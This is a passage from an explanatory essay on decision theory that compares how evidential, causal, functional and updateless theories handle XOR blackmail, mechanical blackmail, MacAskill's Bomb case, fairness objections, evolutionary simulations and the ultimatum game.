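An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy but scrupulously honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

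- she has no termites and will pay on receiving the letter
- she has termites and will not pay on receiving the letter

The letter explains this rule, and the agent who receives it must decide whether to pay. Suppose the predictor is never wrong, and let *q* be the probability of termites before any letter arrives.

| | Termites (probability *q*) | No termites (probability 1 − *q*) |
|---|---|---|
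| Policy of paying | no letter; loses $1,000,000 | letter; loses $1,000 |
| Policy of refusing | letter; loses $1,000,000 | no letter; loses nothing |

A policy of refusing has an expected cost of *q* × $1,000,000. A policy of paying costs that much plus (1 − *q*) × $1,000. The chance of termites is *q* under both policies, so the extra money buys nothing. If *q* is 10%, paying adds $900 to an expected loss of $100,000. (Levinstein and Soares put the extra cost at the full $1,000, because they count the payment even when there are termites. But a payer who has termites never gets the letter.)

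An EDT agent pays because, once she has the letter, paying would prove that she has no termites and refusing would prove that she has them. She therefore compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. Anyone who can predict her can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house has no termites.

The predictor need not be perfect. Suppose *q* is 10% and the predictor is right about her response only 51% of the time, so that the letter's claim is sometimes false. The probability of termites, given the letter, is about 9.6% if she pays and 10.4% if she refuses. The difference is worth about $7,200 to her, so she still pays.

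CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but they differ on what would have happened if they had paid. A CDT agent with termites thinks she would still have had the letter and the termites, but $1,000 less, which would mean the infallible predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent with termites thinks that if her procedure's output had been "pay", the predictor would have foreseen it and sent no letter. She would still have had termites, so she sees no advantage in paying.

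UDT agents also hand over money because of a true statement when Omega tells them how its coin landed. But a policy of paying Omega gains $4,950 on average by the agent's prior, whereas a policy of paying the letter-writer only loses money.

### The evidential theorist's defence

The tickle defence does not help an EDT agent here, because the letter depends on whether she will pay, even if she knows her own motives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that requiring her choice to be ratifiable does not help either, because she still wants to pay when she is sure she will. She refuses only if she gives paying a probability of zero. They agree with Joyce that a theory is in trouble if its followers do well only when someone else has worked out the best act and convinced them they will choose it.

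An evidential theorist can instead argue that payers end up richer. Among people who get the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. This is true, but it leaves out everyone who gets no letter. Suppose 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers hear the rumour, and 10% of each group have termites. The predictor writes to the 900 payers without termites and collects $900,000. It also writes to the 100 refusers with termites and collects nothing. Both groups have 100 infested houses, so the payers are worse off overall. An evidential theorist may answer that the agent knows she got the letter, so she should compare herself only with others who did. This is the same disagreement about updating as in the transparent-box problem.

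David Lewis complained in 1981 that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that an EDT agent may do something just because she would be reassured to learn that she had done it. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2023) think that Lewis was right about EDT but that Newcomb's problem was a poor example. FDT also recommends one-boxing, without treating the choice as news. Isaacs and Levinstein accept XOR blackmail as evidence for Lewis's charge but offer another case that they consider stronger.

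In their case, John's captors toss a fair coin in private. They will free him if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before doing either, they show him one light in each of two rounds. After heads, each light has a 90% chance of being green, and after tails, each has a 90% chance of being red. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is sure he will make the same choice every time he sees red.

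John sees a red light. If he does not pay, he should put the chance of torture at 90%. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, looking at a light that he rigged in the first. Rigging makes red lights more common after both heads and tails, so a red light is a weaker sign of tails. In a version where one light is bright and the other dim, so that John never has the same experience twice, paying lowers the probability of torture from 90% to about 86.7%. An EDT agent would pay $1 for that reduction.

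But the coin has already landed, and people who pay are tortured as often as people who don't. Isaacs and Levinstein compare John to someone who gets warnings before migraines and pays for false alarms as well, so that each warning will be less worrying. A follower of EDT would not buy false alarms for the future, but would be pleased to learn that they had bought some in the past. Under both CDT and FDT, John should keep his dollar.

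The case does not involve a mysterious predictor, and the argument from riches does not help an evidential theorist with it. Someone who distrusts examples about memory loss can replace the two rounds with twins who are sure to choose alike. A ratifiability requirement would probably stop John from paying, but Isaacs and Levinstein reject such requirements for sometimes forbidding every available act. They also discuss the philosopher Arif Ahmed's reply that a theory is like an ostrich only if it recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem wonderful. EDT does not recommend this. They agree, but still think paying is foolish, whatever one calls it.

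Both cases are strong evidence against EDT in its usual form, but not against updateless EDT, which evaluates policies by the prior. Under the prior, John's chance of torture is 50% and the chance of termites is *q*, whether or not the policy is to pay. An updateless evidential agent therefore refuses to pay in both cases.

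## Blackmail: refusing a threat that has already been made

The letter in XOR blackmail contains no threat, because its sender does not control the termites. An ordinary blackmailer demands money to prevent a harm he has arranged, and CDT agents pay him as readily as EDT agents do.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a case called mechanical blackmail, also from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both him and the agent. He has written a program that will publish it online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them. Once the program is running, he can't call it off, and only a $1,000 payment from the agent within 24 hours will stop it. He wants the money but does not want to incriminate himself, so he starts the program only if he predicts that she will pay when she receives his letter, which has now arrived.

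A CDT agent pays, since the program is already running and she would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. An EDT agent makes the same comparison and also pays. The blackmailer can foresee this, so he can safely threaten them both. Before the threat, either agent would have paid to bind herself to refuse.

An FDT agent refuses to pay, for the same reason that she leaves the $1,000 beside a full transparent box. If her procedure outputs "pay" when she sees the letter, the blackmailer starts the program and she loses $1,000, whereas if it outputs "refuse", he almost certainly leaves her alone. She makes this comparison even after the letter arrives. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, she never receives a letter, so her policy costs her something only when he has misjudged her.

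### How reliable the blackmailer must be

Let *e* be the probability that the blackmailer expects payment from someone who would refuse, and suppose he always recognizes someone who would pay.

| Policy | Chance of receiving the letter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 1 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | *e* | *e* × $1,000,000 |

Refusing is better than paying only if *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a 0.09% chance of error, at which refusing would cost $900 on average. They add that an FDT agent would pay if the chance were 0.011%, but this must be a misprint, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average. At 0.11% it would cost $1,100, and she would pay.

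Under FDT, an agent should therefore sometimes give in to blackmail. Suppose the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about payers and refusers alike, as Newcomb's predictor is. Paying has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 = $990, and refusing has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so an FDT agent pays. Parfit's hitchhiker should keep her word even to a much less reliable driver, because she gives up a small sum for a chance at a large one, whereas someone who refuses blackmail risks a large sum to save a small one. An agent should refuse only if the blackmailer's error rate, *e*, is less than the demand divided by the damage, so for the same damage, refusing a smaller demand requires a more accurate blackmailer.

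*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that extortion works well only if the threatener could gain a lot compared with what he could lose, and if the threat would hurt the target much more than it would hurt him. Neither condition holds for this blackmailer. He risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so he needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment.

Even a blackmailer this careful can still pose a real risk to refusers, because he can be confident that a victim will pay simply because refusers are rare. Suppose that 99 out of 100 possible victims would pay, and that he threatens all of them but also has a 9% chance of threatening the one who would refuse. He collects $99,000 against an expected loss of $90,000, so blackmail is profitable. The refuser also has an expected loss of $90,000, and would do much better to pay. Refusing therefore protects people only if blackmailers can identify them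 as refusers.

### Paying $1 to escape ruin

Schwarz's main example against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory* is a blackmailer who asks for $1, once, to keep quiet about something that would ruin the agent. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible, so even a follower of FDT might receive the demand. The agent is also certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing would not discourage anyone else. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. He considers it irrelevant that agents who refuse are rarely blackmailed, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for someone who has already received the demand.

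A reader called James replied that FDT does recommend paying a demand if it is small enough given the blackmailer's chance of error. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent pays $1 unless the chance of error is below one in a million. Schwarz accepted this but pointed out that the agent would still refuse some very reliable blackmailers. If the chance of error were one in two million, refusing would cost 50 cents on average and paying would cost $1. An agent who received the demand would then accept ruin to follow a policy whose expected cost, before any demand was made, was 50 cents lower.

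This result is very uncomfortable for FDT, although the theory's supporters can say that almost every agent who would refuse keeps her dollar and never hears from the blackmailer. Another reader quoted a different defence by the LessWrong user dxu, in which the person reading the demand may be only a hypothetical version of the agent, in a situation the blackmailer is considering. If she would refuse, she probably is hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical. That seems right unless the blackmailer's predictions are conscious simulations, as Neal suggests for very accurate predictors in Newcomb's problem.

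### Pride instead of a new decision theory

Schwarz agrees that it is often better to be someone who refuses blackmail, but thinks an agent can get this benefit by having different preferences. In his example, Stormy could blackmail Donald over an indiscretion, though exposure would hurt them both. If Donald is so proud that he would rather see them both hurt than give in, CDT tells him to refuse. If Stormy knows this, she will leave him alone. In mechanical blackmail, the agent would have to mind giving in more than she would mind losing $999,000.

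The idea that feelings can serve as commitments has a long history. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* credits Robert Frank, writing in the 1980s, with suggesting that morality evolved to help people commit to acts that would otherwise be irrational. Schwarz recommends Blackburn and Skyrms on the subject. Blackburn's *Ruling Passions* uses game theory and a study of guilt, shame and other moral emotions to explain how ethics grows out of human motives. Skyrms (2014), in *Fairness and commitment*, discusses the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will destroy all human life if anyone attacks the Soviet Union. The machine deters attackers only if they know about it. It also goes off if anyone tampers with it, because its builders would want to switch it off after an attack.

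Like the doomsday machine, pride has to be visible and hard to switch off, but it leaves the agent free to choose. Writing about Newcomb's problem, Schwarz says that people who bind themselves turn their future selves into automatons that carry out a plan instead of making a decision. A proud agent does make a decision when the letter comes, and she most wants to refuse.

With the right preferences, a CDT agent can refuse blackmail, just as she can cooperate with her twin. She still takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, because leaving the $1,000 would neither help nor spite anyone. Schwarz accepts this and says such situations practically never arise in a world like ours.

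A more practical weakness is that pride does not depend on how well the blackmailer predicts. An agent who would rather lose $1,000,000 than give in will refuse even a blackmailer who threatens people at random, whereas an FDT agent would pay him. A designer could give an agent just enough pride for the blackmailers she is likely to meet, but would have to work out which of them she ought to refuse, which is the question FDT is supposed to answer.

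James objected that changing what an agent wants gives up the distinction between her goals and her strategy for achieving them. If she cares only about money, Schwarz's proposal gives her no reason to refuse. Schwarz concedes that such an agent might do better over her life by following FDT, but denies that this makes FDT's advice correct. His proposal is better understood as explaining why sensible people sometimes refuse to pay.

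### Threats and offers

Someone who rejected every proposal of the form "pay me or else" would be safe from blackmail but could never buy anything, since shopkeepers also withhold goods until the customer pays. Armstrong (2013), in *Duller blackmail definitions*, looked for a definition that would let an agent resist blackmail and still negotiate. One reader, Richard Kennaway, suggested that a threat makes its target worse off than if nobody had made it, whether she yields or refuses. Someone who refuses an offer is as well off as she was before it.

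Armstrong replied that this test depends on what one takes as the default. "Pay your taxes and the police will protect your shop" and "pay your taxes and the police won't smash your shop" can both describe a choice between paying and having the shop smashed. They differ in what would have happened if nobody had asked for money.

Philosophers of coercion have the same trouble. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, accounts since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay typically compare the target's situation with some baseline. Nozick's baseline was the normal course of events. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, gives Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than usual, yet is only making them a poorer offer. *Notes to Coercion* mentions an account with an odder result. If Jones strongly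 disapproves of Smith's television watching and Smith offers to stop for a fee, the account implies that Smith is coercing Jones.

In reply to Armstrong, Yudkowsky suggested a test that asks what the other party would do if the target ignored such proposals. A blackmailer who would suffer from publishing the letters would not threaten her. A merchant with other customers would charge the same price anyway, and a photographer who could sell embarrassing pictures to a newspaper would do so. An FDT agent can use this test without first deciding what counts as a threat, because refusing helps her only if the other party would have acted differently if they had expected her to refuse. She would therefore buy the pictures if the price was less than the harm they would do her.

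But the test does not separate blackmail from hard bargaining. A seller who vows never to lower his price might not have made the vow if he had expected buyers to ignore it. Oscar Cunningham, another of Armstrong's readers, thinks blackmail and trade are both about how to divide a gain. If a collector values an object at £1,000 and its owner values it at £9, selling it creates a gain of £991 for them to share. In mechanical blackmail, keeping the secret saves the two parties $2,000,000 in total. The obvious division is $1,000,000 each, and the blackmailer is asking for $1,001,000. On this view, refusing blackmail is refusing an unfair offer, as in the ultimatum game. The default then matters after all, because it determines which division seems fair.

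### Blackmailers who do not predict, or who ignore refusals

Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* claims only that these theories "resist simple forms of blackmail". Mechanical blackmail is simple because the blackmailer wants to avoid threatening people who would refuse. If he instead threatens everybody, the agent's policy doesn't affect whether she gets a letter. Refusing then costs her $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000, so an FDT agent pays.

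A blackmailer who does predict people might therefore try to become one who threatens everybody. *The Blackmail Equation* describes a model of Yudkowsky's in which a baron can reveal his affair with a countess, at a cost of 100 to each of them, and she can pay him 10. The baron considers four tactics and works out how she would respond if she regarded each as a fixed fact:

| Baron's tactic | Countess's best response | Baron gets | Countess gets |
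|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal whatever she does | refuse | −100 | −100 |
| Keep quiet whatever she does | refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | pay | 10 | −10 |

The baron chooses the last tactic and she pays. How much the revelation would hurt him makes no difference, because he expects never to carry out the threat. But if she is certain to refuse whatever he does, and he treats her refusal as fixed, his best tactic is to keep quiet. He wins in the first case because he adapts his tactic to her way of choosing, while she takes his tactic as given. They can't both have this advantage.

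Some readers of the post thought that whoever commits first wins, since a commitment to refuse is useless against a baron who has already bound himself. Others replied that an agent's program determines in advance how she will respond to every commitment, so it does not matter who announces one first. One reader proposed paying only blackmailers who would threaten even someone who was certain to refuse, and only if nobody had deliberately made them that way.

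This proposal fits the reasoning behind FDT. Suppose a blackmailer rewires himself to threaten everybody because he predicts that the agent will then see no point in refusing. If she pays people like him, she gives other blackmailers a reason to do the same. If she refuses, blackmailers who can predict her refusal gain nothing from rewiring themselves. A blackmailer who has always threatened everybody, out of stupidity or spite, will threaten her whether or not she would pay, so she should pay him.

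But the two kinds of blackmailer may send identical letters. If she cannot tell them apart, she has to estimate what fraction of the letters she would get as a payer would have come even if she were a refuser. If the fraction is one in 500, refusing costs her an average of $2,000 for each of those letters and paying costs $1,000, so she should pay every time. A blackmailer might also rewire himself without predicting what she will do. If she has likewise decided to refuse without considering what he might do, the program runs and they each lose $1,000,000.

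## The Bomb case: choosing a certain loss, and how to measure which theory does better

An FDT agent who refuses blackmail is ruined only if the blackmailer misjudges her. In Bomb, the main example in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the agent can also lose everything because of a predictor's mistake, though no one is blackmailing her.

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will slowly burn to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her to predict which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and nothing there if it took Left. Only one in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) of these predictions is wrong. According to a note, the predictor expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe, has a happy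 life, and will never meet another predictor.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the bomb. Let *D* be the sum of money whose loss she would consider as bad as burning to death. (The $100 stands for any cost that would still matter to someone with nobody to trade with.) She compares two policies for what to do if she sees a bomb:

| On seeing a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong | Expected loss |
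|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | no bomb; she takes Left for free | bomb; she burns to death | *D* / 10²⁴ |
| Take Right | bomb; she pays $100 | no bomb; she takes Left for free | just under $100 |

Heighn points out in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* that taking Left is the better policy unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. If she values it at $10 million, the risk of death costs her about a quadrillionth of a cent.

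FDT recommends Left only because the predictor is so accurate. An agent who values her life at $10 million should take Left only if the error rate is below about one in 100,000. If the predictor were wrong 1% of the time, as in Newcomb's problem, she would pay the $100 if she valued her life at more than $9,900.

MacAskill uses the case to defend a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need a theory of expected utility, because nothing is uncertain. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact by arguing that people are certain of whatever they count as evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. He finds FDT's advice here much less plausible than even the worst advice of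 CDT or EDT.

Several readers replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the hitchhiker from paying once she has reached the city. Anyone who thinks she should pay already has a reason to reject the principle, but they can still find it absurd to burn to death to save $100.

Another reader suspected that the tiny probability and the horrible death distort people's judgement. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but had a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning them to death, although they take far larger risks for less when they drive to a shop. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. An FDT agent would then take Left if the predictor was right more than about 91% of the time. Someone who finds taking Left just as absurd in this version is objecting to updatelessness itself.

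### What the simulated agent sees

MacAskill does not say whether the simulated agent sees a bomb, and UDT's recommendation depends on this. If she sees that Left is empty, she takes it because it is free, and what she would do on seeing a bomb never affects the prediction. The real agent can then find a bomb only if the predictor has made a mistake. A UDT agent who finds one would therefore pay the $100, like everyone else.

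The case is a problem for FDT only if the predictor predicts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. If the predictor does this by running a conscious simulation of her, the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulated person or the real one. Suppose her policy is to take Left. The simulated agent always sees a bomb, while the real agent sees one only once in 10²⁴ cases. An agent who sees a bomb is therefore almost certainly the simulation, and by taking Left she saves the real person $100.

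This makes taking Left seem much less mad, but only for an agent who cares about the real person. A purely selfish agent would reason that if she is the simulation, she will stop existing whatever she chooses, and if she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, as Dai has acknowledged. One of MacAskill's readers suggested she could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only people who have already seen it. She would then pay the $100, though another reader thought this would be a strange new kind of selfishness. As in the earlier cases, the argument also fails if the predictor's model is not conscious.

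Anyone really in this situation should also doubt that the predictor was so reliable. Suppose her prior probability that the predictor was a fraud who left a bomb for everybody was more than one in 100,000. If she values her life at $10 million, a policy of taking Left then has an expected cost of over $100, so even a UDT agent would take Right. The case therefore counts against UDT only if she was almost certain beforehand that the predictor was reliable.

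### Judging the choice by how the agent came to face it

Demski replied to MacAskill that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it. Demski calls this the problem's "construction" and thinks we should judge agents by how well they do across the whole construction.

In this case the construction includes the predictor and the error rate. If 10²⁴ agents who would take Left went through it, about one would burn to death and the rest would lose nothing. If 10²⁴ agents who would take Right went through it, almost all of them would pay $100. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who loses a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour and then says it was irrational to make the bet. Another reader, who works at MIRI, compares the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

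The case is disturbing because the agent can still take Right and knows exactly what will happen if she does. These comparisons leave that out, since the gambler can't take back his bet and the passengers can't get off the plane.

Demski's demand helps locate the disagreement. If Left contains a bomb, Right costs $100, and no predictor is involved, an FDT agent pays the $100. Adding the predictor changes the problem for an FDT agent but not for CDT and EDT agents. MacAskill did say how the agent came to face the bomb, so his case meets the demand. But he denies that the people who never saw a bomb are relevant to what she should do now.

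### The great commitment

Another way to accept FDT's advice is to make Schmied's "great commitment", which is to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. The argument starts with blackmail, where everyone agrees that it would be good to commit before the blackmailer makes his prediction. Since nobody can foresee every such situation, Schmied thinks that making one general commitment as early as possible is good by definition.

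Before the prediction, the agent in the Bomb case would have wanted to commit to taking Left, because the risk was so small. If she has made the great commitment, she now takes Left and burns to death, even though she may agree with MacAskill that this is irrational. Schmied wrote a monologue for her to make it believable that a real person might do this.

The argument works best for future predictions, but in the Bomb case the predictor is long dead. If the simulation ran before the agent made her commitment, the commitment could not have caused the predictor to leave out the bomb, so a causal theorist has no reason to make the commitment cover such cases. Schmied answers that almost nobody has ever faced a predictor accurate enough for this to matter. That is true of real people, but the agent in the Bomb case does face such a predictor.

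Schmied leaves open whether anyone could psychologically keep the commitment when faced with death. Schmied also does not prefer this framing and expects it to fail in the end, because anyone who tries to justify taking Left will have to deal with the metaphysical questions it was supposed to avoid, such as whether a choice can change the past.

### Which agents get more utility

MacAskill collects Yudkowsky and Soares's statements that FDT agents get more utility, and finds that they measure utility in several different ways. The choice of measure matters a great deal:

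| What one measures | Which agents do better |
|---|---|
| The result of each choice, given the situation the agent is in | CDT agents, with the bomb, a blackmailer's demand or two full transparent boxes |
| The expected result by the prior, before the prediction | FDT agents in the same three cases, if the predictor is accurate enough |
| Total utility over a lifetime | depends on which problems an agent meets and how others treat her |
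| Average utility across a population | depends also on how many people follow each theory |

Schwarz prefers the first measure. In reply to a reader, he accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is to compare the theories' results in a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. Selfish CDT agents generally do better by this test. He admits he can't prove it is the right test.

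MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly compare the theories over whole lifetimes, as when they ask which theory a parent would want a daughter to follow. He replies that the answer depends on the world and on what the parent knows. Suppose long-dead predictors have filled opaque boxes for her. If he did not know what was in them, he would hope she followed EDT or FDT. If he knew and she didn't, he would hope she followed CDT, since she would then get an extra $1,000 whatever the boxes contained. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory.

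He adds that none of these theories would be the best method for people to use, because no brain could do the calculations, so people need rules of thumb. He compares this to chess, where the winner is whoever checkmates the other player, but a good player follows advice such as not bringing the queen out too early. CDT and EDT are meant to identify which acts are right, as the rules of chess determine who has won. If FDT is instead a method for doing well over a lifetime, it isn't really their rival.

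Demski answers by appealing to self-endorsement, arguing that CDT and EDT agents would often choose FDT for later problems, while FDT agents would keep their own theory. The causal theorist's usual reply, that a good disposition can produce a wrong act, also applies here.

### Fair problems

No theory can do best in every possible situation, because somebody might punish people for following it. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore limit their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does, or would do, in that problem. Burning agents at the stake for following FDT is unfair, because nothing they choose can save them. Newcomb's problem counts as fair, because the predictor fills the box for anyone who is going to one-box, whatever their reasons.

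MacAskill notes that FDT's proponents admit in a footnote that they cannot define the class of "fair" problems exactly. Schwarz argues that if "depends" in the description of a fair problem means correlation, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems. If it means causal influence, Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the agent's winnings depend partly on what is in the box, which she can't influence. He concludes that FDT might do best in many fair problems, but only on a special reading of "depends" made to suit FDT.

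Demski agrees that the paper should have defined fairness in some simple setting, and suggests using the single-agent trees in which UDT is optimal by its prior. The payoffs in such a tree depend only on the agent's policy and on chance, so it can't represent a problem that punishes her for her theory. This definition makes the claim precise, but it will not persuade a critic who rejects the prior as a measure of which theory does better.

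### Procreation

Schwarz offers a case in which FDT agents have worse lives than CDT agents. In it, an agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows that having them would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than not exist. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended having no children, she might well never have been born.

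Suppose, using invented numbers, that a happy life without children is worth 10 to her, a miserable life with them 2, and not existing 0. Suppose also that she would have had only a 10% chance of existing if FDT had recommended against children. An FDT agent values having children at 2 and not having them at 0.1 × 10 = 1, so she has children and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father treats her existence as given, has no children, and gets 10.

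Heighn replies that this is unfair, because the father follows FDT whichever theory his child follows. In a fair version, each agent's father follows the same theory as she does. An FDT agent still gets 2, but a CDT agent gets 1 on average, because her father would probably have had no children.

Heighn also describes a mirror image of Schwarz's case, in which the father always follows CDT. Heighn says that FDT agents would then live happily and CDT agents would not exist. This can't be right, since a father who follows CDT would have no children, so neither FDT nor CDT agents would exist.

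Omnizoid argues that FDT agents could have done better in Schwarz's case by following CDT. Heighn replies in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3* that following CDT was not an option, since the agents could only choose whether to have children. Heighn is right that the case is unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition. By FDT's reasoning, an FDT agent who decided against children would probably not have been born, while a CDT agent who made the same decision would be happy, so the outcome depends on the agent's decision theory as well as the decision.

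But the fair version is not much better for FDT, because the agent already exists and makes herself miserable for a chance of existing that she no longer needs. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* discusses a more vivid example, in which a predictor creates only people who will later cut off their own legs. This problem is fair because the predictor considers only what people will do, and FDT tells them to cut off their legs. Omnizoid, who wrote the post, thinks it is obvious that the chance of being created stops mattering once one exists.

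James, the reader who questioned Schwarz's blackmail example, also doubted that the father could have faced the same choice. He pointed out that the father's own existence would have to depend on the decision in the same way. That would require a grandfather who followed FDT in the same situation, and so on back through the generations. Some first ancestor must have lacked this reason to have children. Schwarz replied that the agent needs only some reason to believe her father was in the same situation, and that CDT and EDT can handle this without paradox.

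### Judging acts and dispositions separately

MacAskill thinks we can keep what is attractive about FDT with a smaller change to CDT. His proposal, global CDT, judges everything by its effects, including acts, habits, rules and characters. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect, but the right sort of person to be may still be someone who cooperates, if she will play again or if others can tell what sort of person she is. MacAskill would not call this "rational irrationality", because the disposition to cooperate is rational and the act of cooperating is irrational, so no one thing is both.

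Schmied thinks this proposal fails in counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Global CDT recommends a disposition to pay if the agent considers it before learning that the coin was bound to land tails, but not afterwards. MacAskill can accept this because he does not think the agent should pay.

Demski's objection is more awkward for MacAskill. We can also judge an algorithm's output for a given input by its effects. If changing that output also changes what the predictor's simulation does, the best output in the Bomb case is "Left". Global CDT then implies that taking Right is the best act but "Left" is the best output, and the agent cannot do both. MacAskill needs a further reason why she should choose the best act over the best output. Guaranteed Payoffs would be one, but FDT's supporters reject it.

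### Agents that reproduce

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) compares the theories by simulating populations in which high-scoring agents tend to reproduce and low-scoring agents tend to die.

The first simulation used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. If both agents cooperated, each got 7 points, and if both defected, each got 4. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator got 1. A third of the agents followed CDT and always defected, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT. Each agent received a signal of its opponent's type, which was right 90% of the time. FDT agents cooperated only if the signal indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, FDT agents could expect 6.8 points, compared with 6.1 for CDT agents and 3.1 for those who always cooperated. FDT agents came to dominate the population.

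This result depended on the signal's accuracy. When the signal was right no more than 60% of the time, FDT agents always defected and did only as well as CDT agents. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time. FDT agents also took over populations that began with a large majority of CDT agents, but only if random mutations sometimes changed an agent's type. Without mutations, CDT agents continued to outnumber them by about nine to one.

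In the second simulation, agents faced transparent boxes that could contain $10,000 and $1,000, and a predictor who was right 99% of the time. FDT agents took over even when they could arise only by mutation from a population that had none. When Topper chose the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominated in three of six runs.

In the third simulation, each agent tried to guess two-thirds of the average guess. The population settled at about 78% FDT agents and 22% CDT agents. This result is weak evidence about CDT because Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another's guesses, which Topper admits was a rather shallow model of how they would reason.

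The first two simulations are better evidence that FDT agents do well where others can read them fairly well. Schwarz accepts much of this, but doesn't think average success in a population shows that a choice is rational. The simulated prisoner's dilemma also favored FDT agents, because no agent could fake the signal. Topper did not include an agent that passed for an FDT agent and then defected, which would have done well at the FDT agents' expense.

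### Unfair problems in matching pairs

*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a post from July 2026, defends the restriction to fair problems with an argument from symmetry. It considers "Newcomb's Revenge", in which an agent can take a sure $1,000 and also gets $1,000,000 if a simulation of her two-boxes in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. In "Newcomb's Apology", she gets the $1,000,000 if the simulation one-boxes instead. The post scores these problems together with two cruder ones, in which somebody simply pays the followers of one theory:

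| Problem | FDT agent gets | CDT agent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, with a perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| Payment for following CDT | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Payment for following FDT | $1,000,000 | $0 |

If both problems in each matching pair get equal weight, the unfair problems cancel out. For example, Revenge and Apology together are worth $1,002,000 to either agent. Only the fair problems then affect the comparison, and FDT does better in many of those.

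FDT agents lose in Newcomb's Revenge only because the simulated agent wrongly believes she is in the ordinary problem. If she knew she might be in a simulation used for Newcomb's Revenge, she would two-box, and the real agent would get $1,001,000. The post therefore also excludes problems in which someone deceives the simulated agent.

A reader objected that Newcomb's problem is itself unfair, because the predictor punishes people for choosing the more useful act. But reversing the problem doesn't put FDT agents at a matching disadvantage. If a predictor filled the box only for people who were going to two-box, FDT agents would two-box and get $1,001,000, the same as CDT agents. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks Newcomb's problem is rigged in FDT's favour in the same way that Newcomb's Revenge is rigged against it.

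The weights are harder to defend. The real world may not contain as many people who reward followers of FDT as people who punish them, so someone choosing a theory for an agent would have to find out which are more common. The cancelling also doesn't remove the Bomb case, which is fair by the post's rules if the agent knows how the simulation works. If we score that case the same way, an FDT agent does better than a CDT agent by almost $100 on average, because her burning to death has a weight of only one in 10²⁴.

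## The ultimatum game: refusing unfair offers without being exploited

A blackmail demand can be seen as an unfair way of dividing a gain. The ultimatum game also raises the question of whether to accept an unfair division, but without any threat. An experimenter gives two people $10 to divide, and one of them, the proposer, suggests a split. If the other, the responder, accepts, each gets the suggested share, and if she refuses, neither gets anything. They play only once.

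Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* compares the game to selling a used car in a town with one seller and one buyer. The car is worth $5,000 to the seller and $8,000 to the buyer, so a sale creates a gain of $3,000. A buyer who refuses to pay more than $5,300 offers the seller a tenth of the gain, like a proposer who offers $1 out of $10.

Suppose offers must be in whole dollars, starting at $1. A CDT responder accepts $1, because refusing would leave her with nothing. An EDT responder also accepts, because she has already seen the offer and expects to get nothing if she refuses. A proposer who can predict this offers $1 and keeps $9.

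Game theorists usually reach the same answer by working backwards from the responder's choice. As *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026) explains, the game has other Nash equilibria, in which the proposer offers the least that the responder will accept. If she would refuse anything below $5 and he offers $5, neither can gain by changing strategy. Subgame perfection, a requirement that UDT drops, rules this out because she would do better to accept $4 if he offered it.

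### How a policy of refusing changes the offer

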